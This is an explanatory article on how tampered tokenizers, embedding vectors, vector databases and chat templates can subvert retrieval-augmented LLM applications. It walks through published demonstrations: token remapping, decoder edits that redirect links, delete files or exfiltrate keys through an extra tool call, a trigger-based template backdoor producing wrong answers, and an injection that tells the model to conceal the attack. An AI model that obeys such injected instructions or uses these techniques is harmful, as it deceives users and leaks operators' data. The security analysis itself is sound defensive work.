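# Compromised tokenizers, embedding services and vector databases in retrieval-augmented LLM applications

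## How a retrieval application turns text into numbers and back

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building software that answers questions. For each question, the application fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to a large language model (LLM), which uses them to answer. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit the method to the AI research team at Facebook, now Meta, which introduced it in 2020. RAG is useful because the documents can supply information missing from the model's training data, such as last week's prices or a firm's private files, and people can update them quickly.

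Developers of a retrieval application write rather little of it themselves. They take the language model from one supplier and often take the parts between the documents and the model from others: the tokenizer that turns text into numbers, the embedding model that turns text into vectors, and the database that stores and compares those vectors. Someone who alters one of these parts can change which passages the model receives, or the text that comes out, without changing the application's code or, usually, the documents.

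### One question from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that answers questions using its staff handbook, and an employee asks how many days of leave carry over into the next year.

Before anyone can ask a question, software has to load the handbook. It first splits the documents into passages, which most of the literature calls "chunks". Mu and colleagues explain that passage size is a compromise, because a long passage obscures its central point and a short one may split an idea. A tokenizer then converts each passage into tokens. A token is a piece of text (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that a model handles as one number. The tokenizer holds the table that links pieces to numbers, and can also use it to turn numbers back into text.

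The embedding model, a neural network, then turns the token numbers into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the whole passage. It is trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. Several papers call this network the retriever. The application saves each vector with its passage in a vector database, which is software that returns the stored entries nearest to a query.

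The embedding model may run on the company's own machines or on someone else's. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* describes the second arrangement, in which the application sends a text to the service, receives a vector of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers depending on the model, and stores it. If a Python developer using Chroma, an open-source vector database, doesn't specify an embedding model, the software automatically downloads all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and runs it locally, according to Chroma's *Embedding Functions*. Companies that build on Anthropic's Claude models need another supplier for embeddings because Anthropic offers no embedding model of its own, according to its *Embeddings*, which uses Voyage AI in its examples.

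When a developer marks a text as a query, Voyage's service also puts "Represent the query for retrieving supporting documents:" in front of it and embeds the longer string. Voyage documents this, and it is harmless. But a service can embed different text from what the application sent, and nobody could tell from the numbers it returns.

When the employee asks about leave, the same tokenizer and embedding model turn the question into a vector, and the database looks for stored vectors close to it. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides this step in two: an index finds the nearest vectors and returns their identifiers, and the database then fetches the records with those identifiers from storage. The developer sets the number of passages to fetch, k, and the k stored passages that rank closest to the query are usually called the top-k. The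 search compares only vectors and does not use the passages' wording.

Large databases take two shortcuts. The first is an approximate index, which finds near vectors without comparing the query with every stored vector. One common design, the HNSW graph, links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query, though it occasionally misses a near vector. The second is quantisation, which stores vectors (or a model's weights) at lower numerical precision. According to Anthropic, 8-bit integers reduce storage by a factor of four and single bits by a factor of 32, compared with the usual 32-bit numbers. Some applications add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with the text of each fetched passage and reorders the passages. A reranker can move a bad passage down the list, but it cannot add a good one that the search missed.

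A chat template, a small program shipped with the language model's own tokenizer, then arranges the company's standing instructions (the system text), the employee's question and the retrieved passages into one text prompt. The tokenizer converts the prompt into tokens, the model predicts output tokens, and the tokenizer decodes them into text. Divyanshu (2026) points out in *Tokenizer Tampering* that decoding is the last step before the output reaches the user or a program that acts on it.

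### Two tokenizers

A retrieval application usually uses two tokenizers. The embedding model's tokenizer processes the passages at loading time and the question later. The language model's tokenizer processes the finished prompt and the answer.

OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows how far apart two tokenizers from one supplier can be. OpenAI's embedding models use a tokenizer called cl100k_base. Its language model gpt-4o uses o200k_base, and Docs.rs' *tiktoken rs*, the documentation of a third-party library, gives o200k_base for GPT-5 as well. Both split "antidisestablishmentarianism" into six tokens:

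| Tokenizer | Pieces and their numbers |
|---|---|
| cl100k_base | ant 519, idis 85342, establish 34500, ment 479, arian 8997, ism 2191 |
| o200k_base | ant 493, idis 129901, est 376, ablishment 160388, arian 21203, ism 2367 |

Four of the six pieces agree and none of the numbers do. A token number therefore means nothing apart from the table that the model trained with. (The two tokenizers in an application can coincide. The older GPT-4 used cl100k_base, the same as the embedding models.)

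The embedding model's tokenizer only encodes, because the model outputs a vector rather than tokens. Altering this tokenizer changes the vectors and therefore which passages are retrieved. The language model's tokenizer both encodes and decodes, so altering it can distort a prompt that contains the right passages or turn a correct prediction into the wrong words. Anyone tracing the source of a wrong answer has to check both tokenizer files.

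Tokenizer files get little attention when they arrive. OpenAI's tiktoken library downloads a tokenizer's data the first time a program uses it and needs no connection afterwards. The Hugging Face libraries, which many open models rely on, load the tokenizer from a local cache or from Hugging Face's site. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* notes that the user often doesn't see this happen.

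### Measuring closeness

"Nearest" needs a measure, and the usual one in retrieval is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. OpenAI and Voyage both return vectors of length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the dot product equals the cosine. For such vectors the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so ranking passages by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine.

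An embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show what an attacker can do. In this example, the employee's question points along 0°. Passage A, the right one, gives the carry-over rule for employees and is at +10°. Passage B gives the carry-over rule for contractors and is at −15°. Passage C gives the canteen's opening hours and is at +60°.

| Vector | Angle | Coordinates | Cosine with the question |
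|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A, right passage | +10° | (0.985, 0.174) | 0.985 |
| B, competitor | −15° | (0.966, −0.259) | 0.966 |
| C, unrelated | +60° | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 |
| B after alteration | −9° | (0.988, −0.156) | 0.988 |

A ranks first when the vectors haven't been tampered with. The angular margin is how many degrees closer the right passage is to the query than its nearest competitor, which here is 15° − 10° = 5°.

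Suppose that somebody with write access to the database turns B's stored vector 6° towards the question. B moves to −9°, its cosine rises to 0.988, and it now ranks above A. The employee gets the contractors' rule, even though all the text in the handbook, including passage B, is still correct. The altered vector has a cosine of cos 6° = 0.9945 with the original, which to most people would look like a match. A turn of just over 5° would have been enough. An attacker who could also turn A away from the question would need only a little over 2.5° on each.

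The damage depends on k, the number of passages the application fetches. If k is 1, A never reaches the model. If k is 2, both passages do, and the model might well apply the correct rule for the person asking.

The attacker can carry out the same rotation in 1,536 dimensions as in two, because two vectors that point in different directions always span a plane. A turn of 6° spread evenly over 1,536 numbers shifts each one by about 0.003, while a typical entry has a size of about 0.026. A margin of 5° is also not unusual. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured median margins of 5.2° and 7.4° for two embedding models on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

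### Who supplies the parts

The handbook assistant could easily contain all of the following. "Code" in the last column means the code that the company's own developers wrote.

| Part | Usual supplier | What it can read | What an altered version can change | Does the change show in documents or code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model's tokenizer | Publisher of the embedding model | All passages and questions | The vectors, hence the choice of passages | No |
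| Embedding model, run locally | Model publisher, through a public download site | The same, as tokens | The vectors, for all inputs or only for some | No |
| Hosted embedding service | OpenAI, Voyage AI and others | All passages and questions, as text | The vectors it returns | No; nothing changes on the company's side |
| Library or gateway that relays calls to the service | Open-source projects, database makers | The same, plus the access key | The text sent, the vector returned, the destination | Not in the code; perhaps in the list of package versions |
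| Ready-made vectors | Publishers of datasets and update packages | Nothing | The choice of passages | No, if the accompanying text is honest |
| Vector database | Chroma and others, self-run or hosted | Stored passages and vectors, query vectors | Stored vectors, stored texts, the results | Altered text does, altered vectors do not |
| Reranker | Voyage AI and others | The question and the fetched passages | Which passages survive, and their order | No |
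| Chat template | Publisher of the language model | System text, question, passages | The wording and arrangement of the prompt | No |
| Language model's tokenizer | Publisher of the language model | The whole prompt and the whole answer | What the model receives, what the user sees | No |

"Can read" covers very different degrees of danger. A hosted service normally receives every passage and question as readable text, and its operator could keep them. A tokenizer file is data, so it cannot send anything out unless the application lets the model's output trigger actions.

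The row on ready-made vectors covers companies that load embeddings instead of computing their own, which can be faster and more convenient. In earlier work, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis needed about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and update packages for such devices commonly include precomputed vectors. Li and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts many datasets that already include embeddings, in finance, medicine and other fields, and that users often load them assuming the vectors represent the text. The database may not check that they do. Chroma's client for the Rust programming language takes the vector and the document as separate arguments, and a database that never runs the embedding model cannot compare them.

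### Where an attacker can stand

The parts have different suppliers, so an attacker can come at them from several directions.

- The publisher of a model decides what goes into its files in the first place. Users mostly download those files from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, and the publisher can plant a backdoor: a hidden change that leaves a component normal except on inputs the attacker chose.
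- A thief of a publisher's account can swap good files for bad ones under a name that people already trust. An insider who holds a signing key, one of the attackers that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider, is in nearly the same position. A provenance signature shows who produced a file or vector and that it has not changed since, which is no help when the signer is the attacker.
- Somebody who can write to a cache or a build leaves the public copy alone and changes the one that the company runs. NVIDIA names the local cache directory and the building of containers (packaged copies of an application with everything it needs) as places to do this for tokenizers.
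- The operator of a hosted embedding service, or an intruder there, needs no access to the company's machines, and the customer has no file to inspect.
- A writer to the database can change stored vectors or add new ones. This attacker need not know the questions in advance. Li and colleagues exploit hubness, the tendency of a few vectors in a high-dimensional collection to be near neighbours of very many others. They grade their attackers by access, from one who can export the whole database down to one who only uploads a doctored public dataset and waits for a download. That last one is really a publisher again.
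- A stranger on the network has no account and no credentials, and can merely reach a server. This person depends on a flaw in the software. HiddenLayer, the security company where Divyanshu works, has published one under the name ChromaToast: Chroma's Python server could act on embedding settings supplied by a caller before it checked the caller's permissions.

Anybody who can write to a company's build can also change the application's code, and NVIDIA expects tokenizer tampering to come after some other break-in. A tokenizer still attracts attackers because it is a plain text file that they can edit without special tools, and the change does not appear in the code that the developers wrote.

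### Text poisoning is a different attack

Most published attacks on RAG require none of these positions. In text poisoning, an attacker adds passages worded to be retrieved and to mislead the model. According to Mu and colleagues, a passage must be close enough to the target question in vector space to enter the top-k and, once in the prompt, must override the answer the model would otherwise have given. The attacker needs no access to model weights, only some way to get a document into the collection. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) cites high success rates even for attackers with no inside knowledge of the system.

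Research on attacks has also concentrated on stored knowledge. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers whose main subject is an attack by the point where the attacker first acts. In 42 of them, the attacker poisons the stored knowledge before retrieval. Five concern manipulation of retrieval itself, including altered queries and altered retrievers.

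The two families differ in why the application retrieves a passage. In text poisoning, it retrieves the passage because of the wording. Every component works as designed, and anyone who reads the collection can find the evidence. When somebody has altered a component, a passage can surface, or a correct answer can become wrong, for reasons that reading the collection cannot reveal. Some attacks combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues attach harmful text to their planted vectors, and some of the attacks that Xu and colleagues list pair a backdoored retriever with poisoned passages.

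The distinction affects where people draw a system's boundaries. Nouyep and colleagues divide a RAG application into 11 modules and treat preprocessing and vector indexing as internal, with no attack surface of their own, though an attacker may affect them indirectly through documents. This is a fair description for an attacker who can only submit documents, but a poor one for the publisher of the embedding model, because those two modules use the publisher's files.

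## Altered tokenizer files

A model from Hugging Face usually comes with its tokenizer in a text file called tokenizer.json. The largest part of the file is the vocabulary, the table that pairs pieces of text with numbers. The rest is rules for processing text before and after the lookup, which an attacker can also edit.

### What the file holds and how it loads

The source code of SciRS2, a third-party library that reads and writes these files, outlines their fields, and Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) explains the stages those fields control. The last column of this table follows from what each field does.

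| Field | What it does | What an edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizer | Standardises raw text, for instance by putting it in lower case | Replace a word before the lookup |
| Pre-tokenizer | Splits the text into rough chunks | Move the boundaries between tokens |
| Model | Holds the vocabulary and the method for splitting chunks into pieces | Give a word another number, or break it into more pieces |
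| Added tokens | Lists strings with reserved numbers, such as the markers that open a user's turn | Change what the model takes for a marker |
| Post-processor | Puts start and end markers around the numbers | Leave out a marker |
| Decoder | Joins the pieces back into readable text | Distort the output |
| Truncation and padding | Cut long inputs and fill up short ones | Cut off the end of a passage |

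The normalizer changes the input "HELLO World" to "hello world", the pre-tokenizer splits it into two words, the vocabulary maps the words to the token IDs 9906 and 1917, and the post-processor adds a marker at each end.

Some embedding models depend on the markers. Qwen3-Embedding takes its vector from the last token, which should be an end marker, according to smarttasks' *Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B GGUF*, a user's repackaged copy of the model. Without the marker, the vector would come from the last token of the text instead.

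Chat models rely on marker tokens to identify turns, so these added tokens are sensitive even when nobody has altered the tokenizer file. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers and found that all of them convert a typed marker into the same reserved number that the application's software uses. Anyone who controls part of the prompt can therefore forge a turn.

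Hugging Face's recommended loader, AutoTokenizer, needs only the name of the model. It reads the model type from a configuration file, picks the matching tokenizer class and returns a tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Input sequences* describes a lower-level loader that also accepts a revision, which is a specific version of the repository. The default is "main", the repository's current version, so two machines that load the same model name in different months can get different files.

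Neither convenience would matter much if the loader rejected a tampered vocabulary. Ideally each string has one number and each number one string, but NVIDIA points out that common implementations such as AutoTokenizer don't enforce this. (Ordinary tokenizers aren't perfectly reversible either. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), which crafts passages to attack search systems, had to avoid lists of token numbers that change when BERT's tokenizer decodes and re-encodes them.)

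### Giving one word another word's number

NVIDIA's red team, staff who attack systems in order to find their weaknesses, used bert-base-uncased as its example. This is a version of BERT, a widely used language model from Google that reads text but does not chat. In its vocabulary "deny" is number 9772 and "allow" is 3499. The team gave "deny" the number 3499 and left everything else alone. The sentence "deny all unauthorized users" then changes as follows:

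| File | Start | deny | all | unauthorized | users | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 101 | 9772 | 2035 | 24641 | 5198 | 102 |
| Altered | 101 | 3499 | 2035 | 24641 | 5198 | 102 |

The second row is exactly what the original file produces for "allow all unauthorized users". The model receives only the numbers, and nothing in them shows that the user typed something else.

The edit is detectable because two strings now share 3499 and none has 9772. Software that decodes 3499 may therefore print either word. NVIDIA notes that an attacker could remap another number so that the decoded text matches what the user typed. An application that logs only text would then record "deny" as the input and contain no sign of the change. The change is also hard to spot by eye. NVIDIA's own post misprints 9772 as 9722 in one place.

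NVIDIA shows the token numbers but does not report how a model's answers changed. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues had already measured how a similar attack changes a model's answers in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023). Earlier backdoors required the attacker to train a model, which takes data, time and computing power. Huang and colleagues planted theirs in two ways, both by editing only the tokenizer.

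The first is a swap, in which a trigger word and another word exchange numbers. For a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, they wanted "good" and "great" to count as negative. They looked up an opposite word in the model's table of word vectors, collected its nearest neighbours, and paired these with the triggers so that the total distance between paired words was as large as possible. The second is an insertion. They rearranged the entries so that a name splits into two pieces, one of which has the number of an extra word. The model then receives "Obama" as, say, "good Obama". Insertion fails for a name like "U.S.", whose pieces are already single characters.

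| Task | Models | Swap succeeded | Insertion succeeded | Cost on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 78–87% | 70–97% | About 0.7 points of AUC (a measure of a classifier's accuracy) for swaps, about 3 for insertions |
| Finding names | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | 100% | 80–92% | About 0.2 points of F1 (a measure of errors and omissions) for swaps, 0.3 to 4.3 for insertions |
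| English to German | BERT2BERT, mBART50, T5 | 100% | 100% | None in sentences without the trigger |

Some of the perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the swap hides names almost by definition. A model that never receives the name "Reuters" cannot find it. The sentiment results are more informative, because the swap had to mislead the classifier with one word among many, and it usually did. In translation, a headline about Hillary Clinton's lead in a poll came out in German with "Normale Person" in place of her name.

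Huang and colleagues tested the attack on nine classifiers and translators, mostly small by today's standards, and did not test retrieval. But the models covered the three main methods of splitting text into tokens, and the attack worked on all of them.

### Changing the words that come out

Divyanshu's demonstrations of May 2026 use the other direction, the conversion of numbers back to text. Each one changed the string paired with a single number in the vocabulary of Phi-4, an open language model from Microsoft.

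One edit replaced the "://" in web addresses with a longer string, so every address the model produces leads to the attacker's server first. The server records the request and forwards it to the real site, so the user still gets the expected page.

Another edit replaced a command that lists the files in a folder with one that deletes a file of secrets. The model still predicted the correct token number, but the altered tokenizer translated it into the delete command, which the program that runs commands then received.

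The third had the widest reach. A language model that can use tools writes structured requests for other software to carry out, and each list of requests ends with a closing bracket. Divyanshu changed the string for that bracket so that it also contained a second request. Every legitimate tool call then came with a second one, which in the demonstration sent the machine's environment variables, including cloud access keys, to the attacker.

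*Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy ControlPlane, explains the choice of targets. An attacker can't know what users will ask, but every web address contains the same punctuation and every list of tool calls ends in a bracket. The output also stays well formed, so the receiving software raises no error. Because the model is public, the attacker can test substitutions on a private copy first.

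Holmes also writes that the end user sees no sign of the attack, but that claim is too strong. In the folder demonstration, the model's report of success included the destructive command, because the altered entry decodes the same way in the reply. To hide the attack in the other two demonstrations, Divyanshu had the attacker's server return text telling the model not to mention what had happened. This is a second attack, prompt injection, and it works only if the model follows the instruction.

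Altered tokenizer files can also do harm when an assistant only answers questions, though the potential damage is smaller. If the handbook assistant ends its answers with links to the source documents, the first edit would route employees' clicks through an attacker's server. NVIDIA describes a simpler case, in which the model correctly produces the token for "deny" and the tokenizer decodes it as "allow".

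### Why the weights stay clean

A model's first layer uses each token number to pick a row from a table of vectors, and its last layer scores each possible next token number. All the attacks so far change the text attached to a number, which is stored outside the weights. The weights file therefore stays byte-for-byte identical, and any test that feeds token numbers directly to the model gives the usual results.

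The same separation helps the change survive fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a new purpose. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights and normally keeps the vocabulary, so Divyanshu concludes that a tampered tokenizer passes to every model derived from the original. NVIDIA adds that one tokenizer may serve hundreds of derived models.

Divyanshu argues from how fine-tuning works that the attack survives it, but reports no experiment. The altered file certainly survives, but its effect might weaken. If a company fine-tunes with the file on plenty of its own text, the weights adapt to the token IDs it produces, and the model could learn to handle the changed entry differently. A short fine-tuning run on unrelated material probably wouldn't affect the attack.

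The attack works with SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF, three common formats for distributing models. SafeTensors and ONNX files hold the weights or the model's calculation, and software that loads them with Hugging Face's library reads tokenizer.json separately. The GGUF format, popular for running models on personal computers, stores the vocabulary in the file's own metadata, where an attacker can edit it without touching the weights. A fingerprint of a whole GGUF file therefore covers both the weights and the tokenizer, whereas a fingerprint of a SafeTensors file doesn't cover the tokenizer.

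### What happens to retrieval

If somebody makes the deny/allow edit in the embedding model's tokenizer, the effect on retrieval follows from a short calculation. Write T(s) for the list of numbers that the tokenizer produces from a text s, and F for the network that turns those numbers into a vector. The embedding of s is then

e(s) = F(T(s))

Suppose an altered tokenizer, T′, gives "deny" the same number as "allow", and two texts s and t are identical except that s has "deny" where t has "allow". Then T′(s) = T′(t), so the network F returns the same vector for both texts. The cosine between the two vectors is 1, however good the network is and however many dimensions it uses.

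A collection might contain an old policy, "Allow contractors remote access", and its replacement, "Deny contractors remote access". Whether the application confuses them depends on whether it uses the altered file to embed the policies, new questions, or both. It may use the file for only one of these, because the index keeps vectors computed months ago, while the service that embeds new questions may have loaded its tokenizer yesterday. The table assumes that the embedding model distinguished the two policies before the edit.

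| Edit | Only questions pass through the altered file | Only stored passages do | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deny" gets the number of "allow" | A question about denying fetches the old policy; one about allowing works normally | The policies tie | The policies tie |
| "deny" and "allow" trade numbers | Each question fetches the opposite policy | Each question fetches the opposite policy | The errors cancel, unless a question uses another word, such as "refuse" |

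A tie is less harmful than a reversal. In a tie, if the application fetches one passage, details of the index determine which policy the employee gets. If it fetches several, both policies usually reach the language model, which has its own intact tokenizer and can detect that they contradict each other. In a reversal, an application that fetches only one passage (k = 1) gives the model a real, correctly worded policy that is the wrong one for the question.

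A consistent swap does little damage to exact matches (bottom right cell), because the question and the passage change in the same way. The swap that Huang and colleagues used against classifiers would therefore work poorly against a retrieval system that loads the same tokenizer file for both questions and passages.

The effect is smaller in practice because real policies seldom differ in a single word, and the rest of the wording still separates them. Embedding models are also bad at opposites even before any tampering. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity, and in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) most of the general-purpose models failed a simple test of distinguishing a sentence from its negation. Those tests concern "not" rather than pairs like "deny"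 and "allow", but they suggest that the original margin between opposite policies is often small. An attacker who merges the two words may therefore be removing a distinction that the application could hardly rely on. The reversal, by contrast, works best on a model that handles opposites well.

Research on software that rephrases questions before searching suggests that the choice of word matters too. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) examined 648 financial questions and found that rephrasing made the results worse for 225 and better for 122. In one failure, "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" became "rollover stock", while the relevant document used only "transfer". But rephrasing also replaced words in about 95% of the questions whose results stayed the same. The effect depended on whether the new word moved the question towards the documents' vocabulary or away from it, so an attacker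 who picks words at random would probably achieve little.

NVIDIA's edit should work unchanged on some embedding models. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports that most embedding models are fine-tuned from older models such as BERT or T5 and inherit their tokenizers. If a model inherits the bert-base-uncased vocabulary, an attacker would change token IDs 9772 and 3499. T5 has a different vocabulary, so the attacker would have to look up the IDs for the same words. The model's tokenizer file shows which vocabulary it uses.

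The closest thing to a measurement is a project by three students at Georgia Tech. Zhong, Wu and Honda (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Dense Retrieval*, set out to test "poisoned tokenizers", but they altered no tokenizer file. They changed a software library so that each token in a question had a fixed chance of having a random whole number from 0 to 9 added to its own. The stored passages stayed as they were. They tested five retrievers on three sets of questions, and the averages work out as follows:

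| Retriever | Top result correct, no noise | Noise on 5% of tokens | Noise on 20% of tokens | Share of accuracy lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 77% | 74% | 60% | 22% |
| BERT | 76% | 72% | 57% | 25% |
| Contriever | 71% | 68% | 56% | 21% |
| DPR | 52% | 45% | 29% | 45% |
| SimCSE | 34% | 31% | 20% | 40% |

SimCSE lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues count it among the least affected models. However, its original accuracy was low, and its proportional loss was nearly as large as DPR's.

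The experiment confirms that wrong token numbers in questions make retrieval worse, by an amount that varies a lot between models. It does not test the deny/allow case, because random noise changes a given word in some questions but not others, while an altered vocabulary changes only the chosen word and does so every time. Nobody appears to have published a retrieval test of such a targeted change, so the reversals and ties above are derived rather than measured.

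### Tokenizer drift

Some changes to a tokenizer alter how many tokens a text uses, not what its words mean. TrendAI's *When Tokenizers Drift*, an analysis from the security company Trend Micro, calls this tokenization drift and stresses that it can happen by accident. For example, an engineer might copy a tokenizer from another project or pull the latest version without checking it, and the model keeps working.

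Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from small units and joins frequent pairs according to a list of merges. "New York City!" might be four tokens, but if somebody deletes the common merges, the tokenizer splits it into single characters, producing more than a dozen tokens.

TrendAI altered the merges of several small open models and ran short sentences in English, Hindi and Chinese through the original and altered versions, three times each. The altered tokenizers produced about 2.09 times as many tokens per character as the originals. At TrendAI's assumed price of $8 per million tokens, a thousand English requests of 1,500 characters would cost about $8.17 instead of $3.85. The slowest 5% or so of tokenizing jobs took 8 to 40% longer. In GPT-2, the only model for which TrendAI compared languages, Hindi and Chinese had larger increases in token count than English. TrendAI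 acknowledges that its samples were small, and the exact increase depends on which merges are removed.

The extra cost of an altered tokenizer file falls on companies that run the model themselves. TrendAI also applies its cost estimate to hosted services, but a hosted service that receives text splits it into tokens and counts them with its own tokenizer. An altered file on the customer's machine would make the customer's cost forecasts wrong but would not change the bill.

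For retrieval, the loss of space is probably a bigger problem than the higher bill. In TrendAI's test, a window of 4,000 tokens (the most that a model with that limit accepts at once) held about 12,500 characters of English before the change and about 5,900 after it. Five retrieved passages of 2,000 characters each fit before the change, with room for the question, but only two fit afterward. The application must drop the other three or cut something else, possibly the company's instructions.

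Embedding models have input limits too, and software commonly cuts off whatever exceeds them. If an altered tokenizer doubles the number of tokens in a passage, the vector may represent only the first half, and a rule in the second half becomes very hard to find. An attacker can cause the same result more directly by changing the truncation setting in tokenizer.json. TrendAI did not measure retrieval or answer quality, so this effect too is inferred from the design rather than observed.

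A rising token count doesn't prove that the tokenizer has changed. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack in which a contractor hired to fine-tune a model trains it to write its answers in shorter tokens, and so more of them. The text looks much the same but costs more to produce, even though the tokenizer is unchanged.

For its second demonstration, TrendAI uploaded a copy of TinyLlama, a small chat model, to Hugging Face with altered normalizer rules and connected it to a customer-service bot. A "yes" led to the download of a harmless antivirus test file. The main fault was in the bot's software, which executed any reply that was a valid command. But the method is relevant to retrieval because a normalizer rule can replace "deny" with "allow" before the vocabulary lookup. The model then receives the same token IDs as in NVIDIA's example, while the vocabulary remains one-to-one.

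### Who can change the file

These attacks require write access to the tokenizer file. An attacker with that access on a company's servers could often alter the application too, so changing the tokenizer might add little in that case.

The usual argument is that an attacker who publishes a model needs no access to anyone's servers. Holmes describes the method this way: "Upload a poisoned model to a public repository and wait." Huang and colleagues proposed the same method in 2023 and suggested that an attacker could attract users by claiming record results or a rare specialism. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) argues that an attacker can download a public embedding model, alter it and publish it again. The paper's attack changes the weights, but the package also contains the tokenizer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey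 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation among the weaknesses of the model supply chain, alongside malicious model files and compromised add-ons.

The reply is right about access but gives little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed. Holmes cites nearly three million public model repositories on Hugging Face and 167 million downloads of its tokenizers library in April 2026. These usage figures don't measure how many people would choose a stranger's copy over the original, and a company that downloads from the original publisher is exposed only if that publisher turns malicious or loses control of the account. NVIDIA, Divyanshu, TrendAI, and Huang and colleagues each describe tampering they carried out themselves, and none reports finding a real attacker using an altered tokenizer.

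Publishing on a hub also gives an attacker limited control over retrieval. A company that downloads an altered embedding model and uses it for both questions and stored passages is in the last column of the retrieval table, where opposite policies tie or the errors cancel. To make a question fetch the opposite policy, the attacker needs the questions and the passages to pass through different tokenizer files. An intruder on the server that handles questions can arrange this. A publisher would have to release a clean tokenizer, wait for customers to build their indexes, and then replace it with an altered one. This would affect customers who keep loading "main" without rebuilding their indexes.

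## Altered chat templates and transplanted vocabularies

The chat template comes in the same download as the tokenizer. Editing it gives an attacker more control over answers than editing the vocabulary does, because a template edit can give the model new instructions in plain English, while a vocabulary edit substitutes one string for another.

### A program that writes the prompt

Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Each model family has its own markers, so the publisher supplies a template that puts the right ones around each message. The handbook assistant labels its standing instructions "system" and the employee's question "user", and developers commonly paste the retrieved passages into one of these two messages.

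Publishers write most templates in Jinja2, a language that generates text using conditions, loops and string operations. Ordinary templates need these features, for example to format tool calls. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the inference engine, the software that loads and runs the model, executes the template on every request.

GGUF files store the chat template in their metadata. They usually reach users through a third party, because model developers tend to release full-precision weights, which volunteers then compress and republish. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files containing 3,130 distinct templates.

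In 2024 a researcher disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, executed chat templates without restricting what they could do, so a malicious template could run any code on the machine. The developers have since fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-34359). The attacks below still work on patched software because the altered template only assembles text, which is what templates are meant to do.

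### An instruction that appears only with a trigger

Write C(m) for the prompt that the original template builds from a conversation m. The altered template, C′, looks for a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker:

C′(m) = the attacker's instruction + C(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger

C′(m) = C(m), otherwise

Suppose the trigger is "carry over" and the instruction tells the handbook assistant to overstate the number of days.

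| Employee's message | Prompt from the original template | Prompt from the altered template |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I reset my password?" | Standing instructions, passages, question | Exactly the same text |
| "How many days of leave carry over?" | Standing instructions, passages, question | Attacker's instruction, then the same text |

Fogel and colleagues needed fewer than ten extra lines for this, in templates that can run to hundreds. The weights and training data are unchanged. Retrieval also works normally, so somebody investigating the wrong answer finds that the database returned the right passage. The instruction appears in the logs only if the application records the prompt after the template runs, and only for requests with the trigger.

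The employee may not have to type the trigger. If the application pastes retrieved passages into the user's message, a phrase in the handbook can serve as the trigger. Fogel and colleagues similarly altered a web-browsing assistant's template to check the latest message for the labels of a card-payment form. In all four trials, when the assistant reached a checkout page, it sent the fictitious card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase.

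### Two studies with different designs

The template in *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the same instruction to every prompt, along the lines of "if the sentence contains this word, classify it as positive", and the language model has to detect the trigger itself.

| | Fogel and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What checks for the trigger | The template | The language model |
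| Models | 18 open models from 7 families | 6 open models; 3 closed ones by imitation |
| Engines | llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM, SGLang | vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library |
| Main tasks | Factual questions, adding a link, using tools | Sorting texts into 2 to 14 categories |
| Triggers | Ordinary requests, such as "please answer precisely" | The string "cf"; the sentence "I watched this movie" |
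| Platform check | Hugging Face's scanners: no warning | Hugging Face's checks: no detection |

In the main test by Fogel and colleagues, the injected instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. Each model answered 500 questions from SQuAD with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and 15% with the altered template plus the trigger. The altered template alone, or the trigger alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

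A second trigger, "include references if relevant", made the models add an attacker's link. They did so in about 90% of answers when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when the instruction called for an encoded version. None added the link without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results on all four engines, as expected, since every engine executes the same template.

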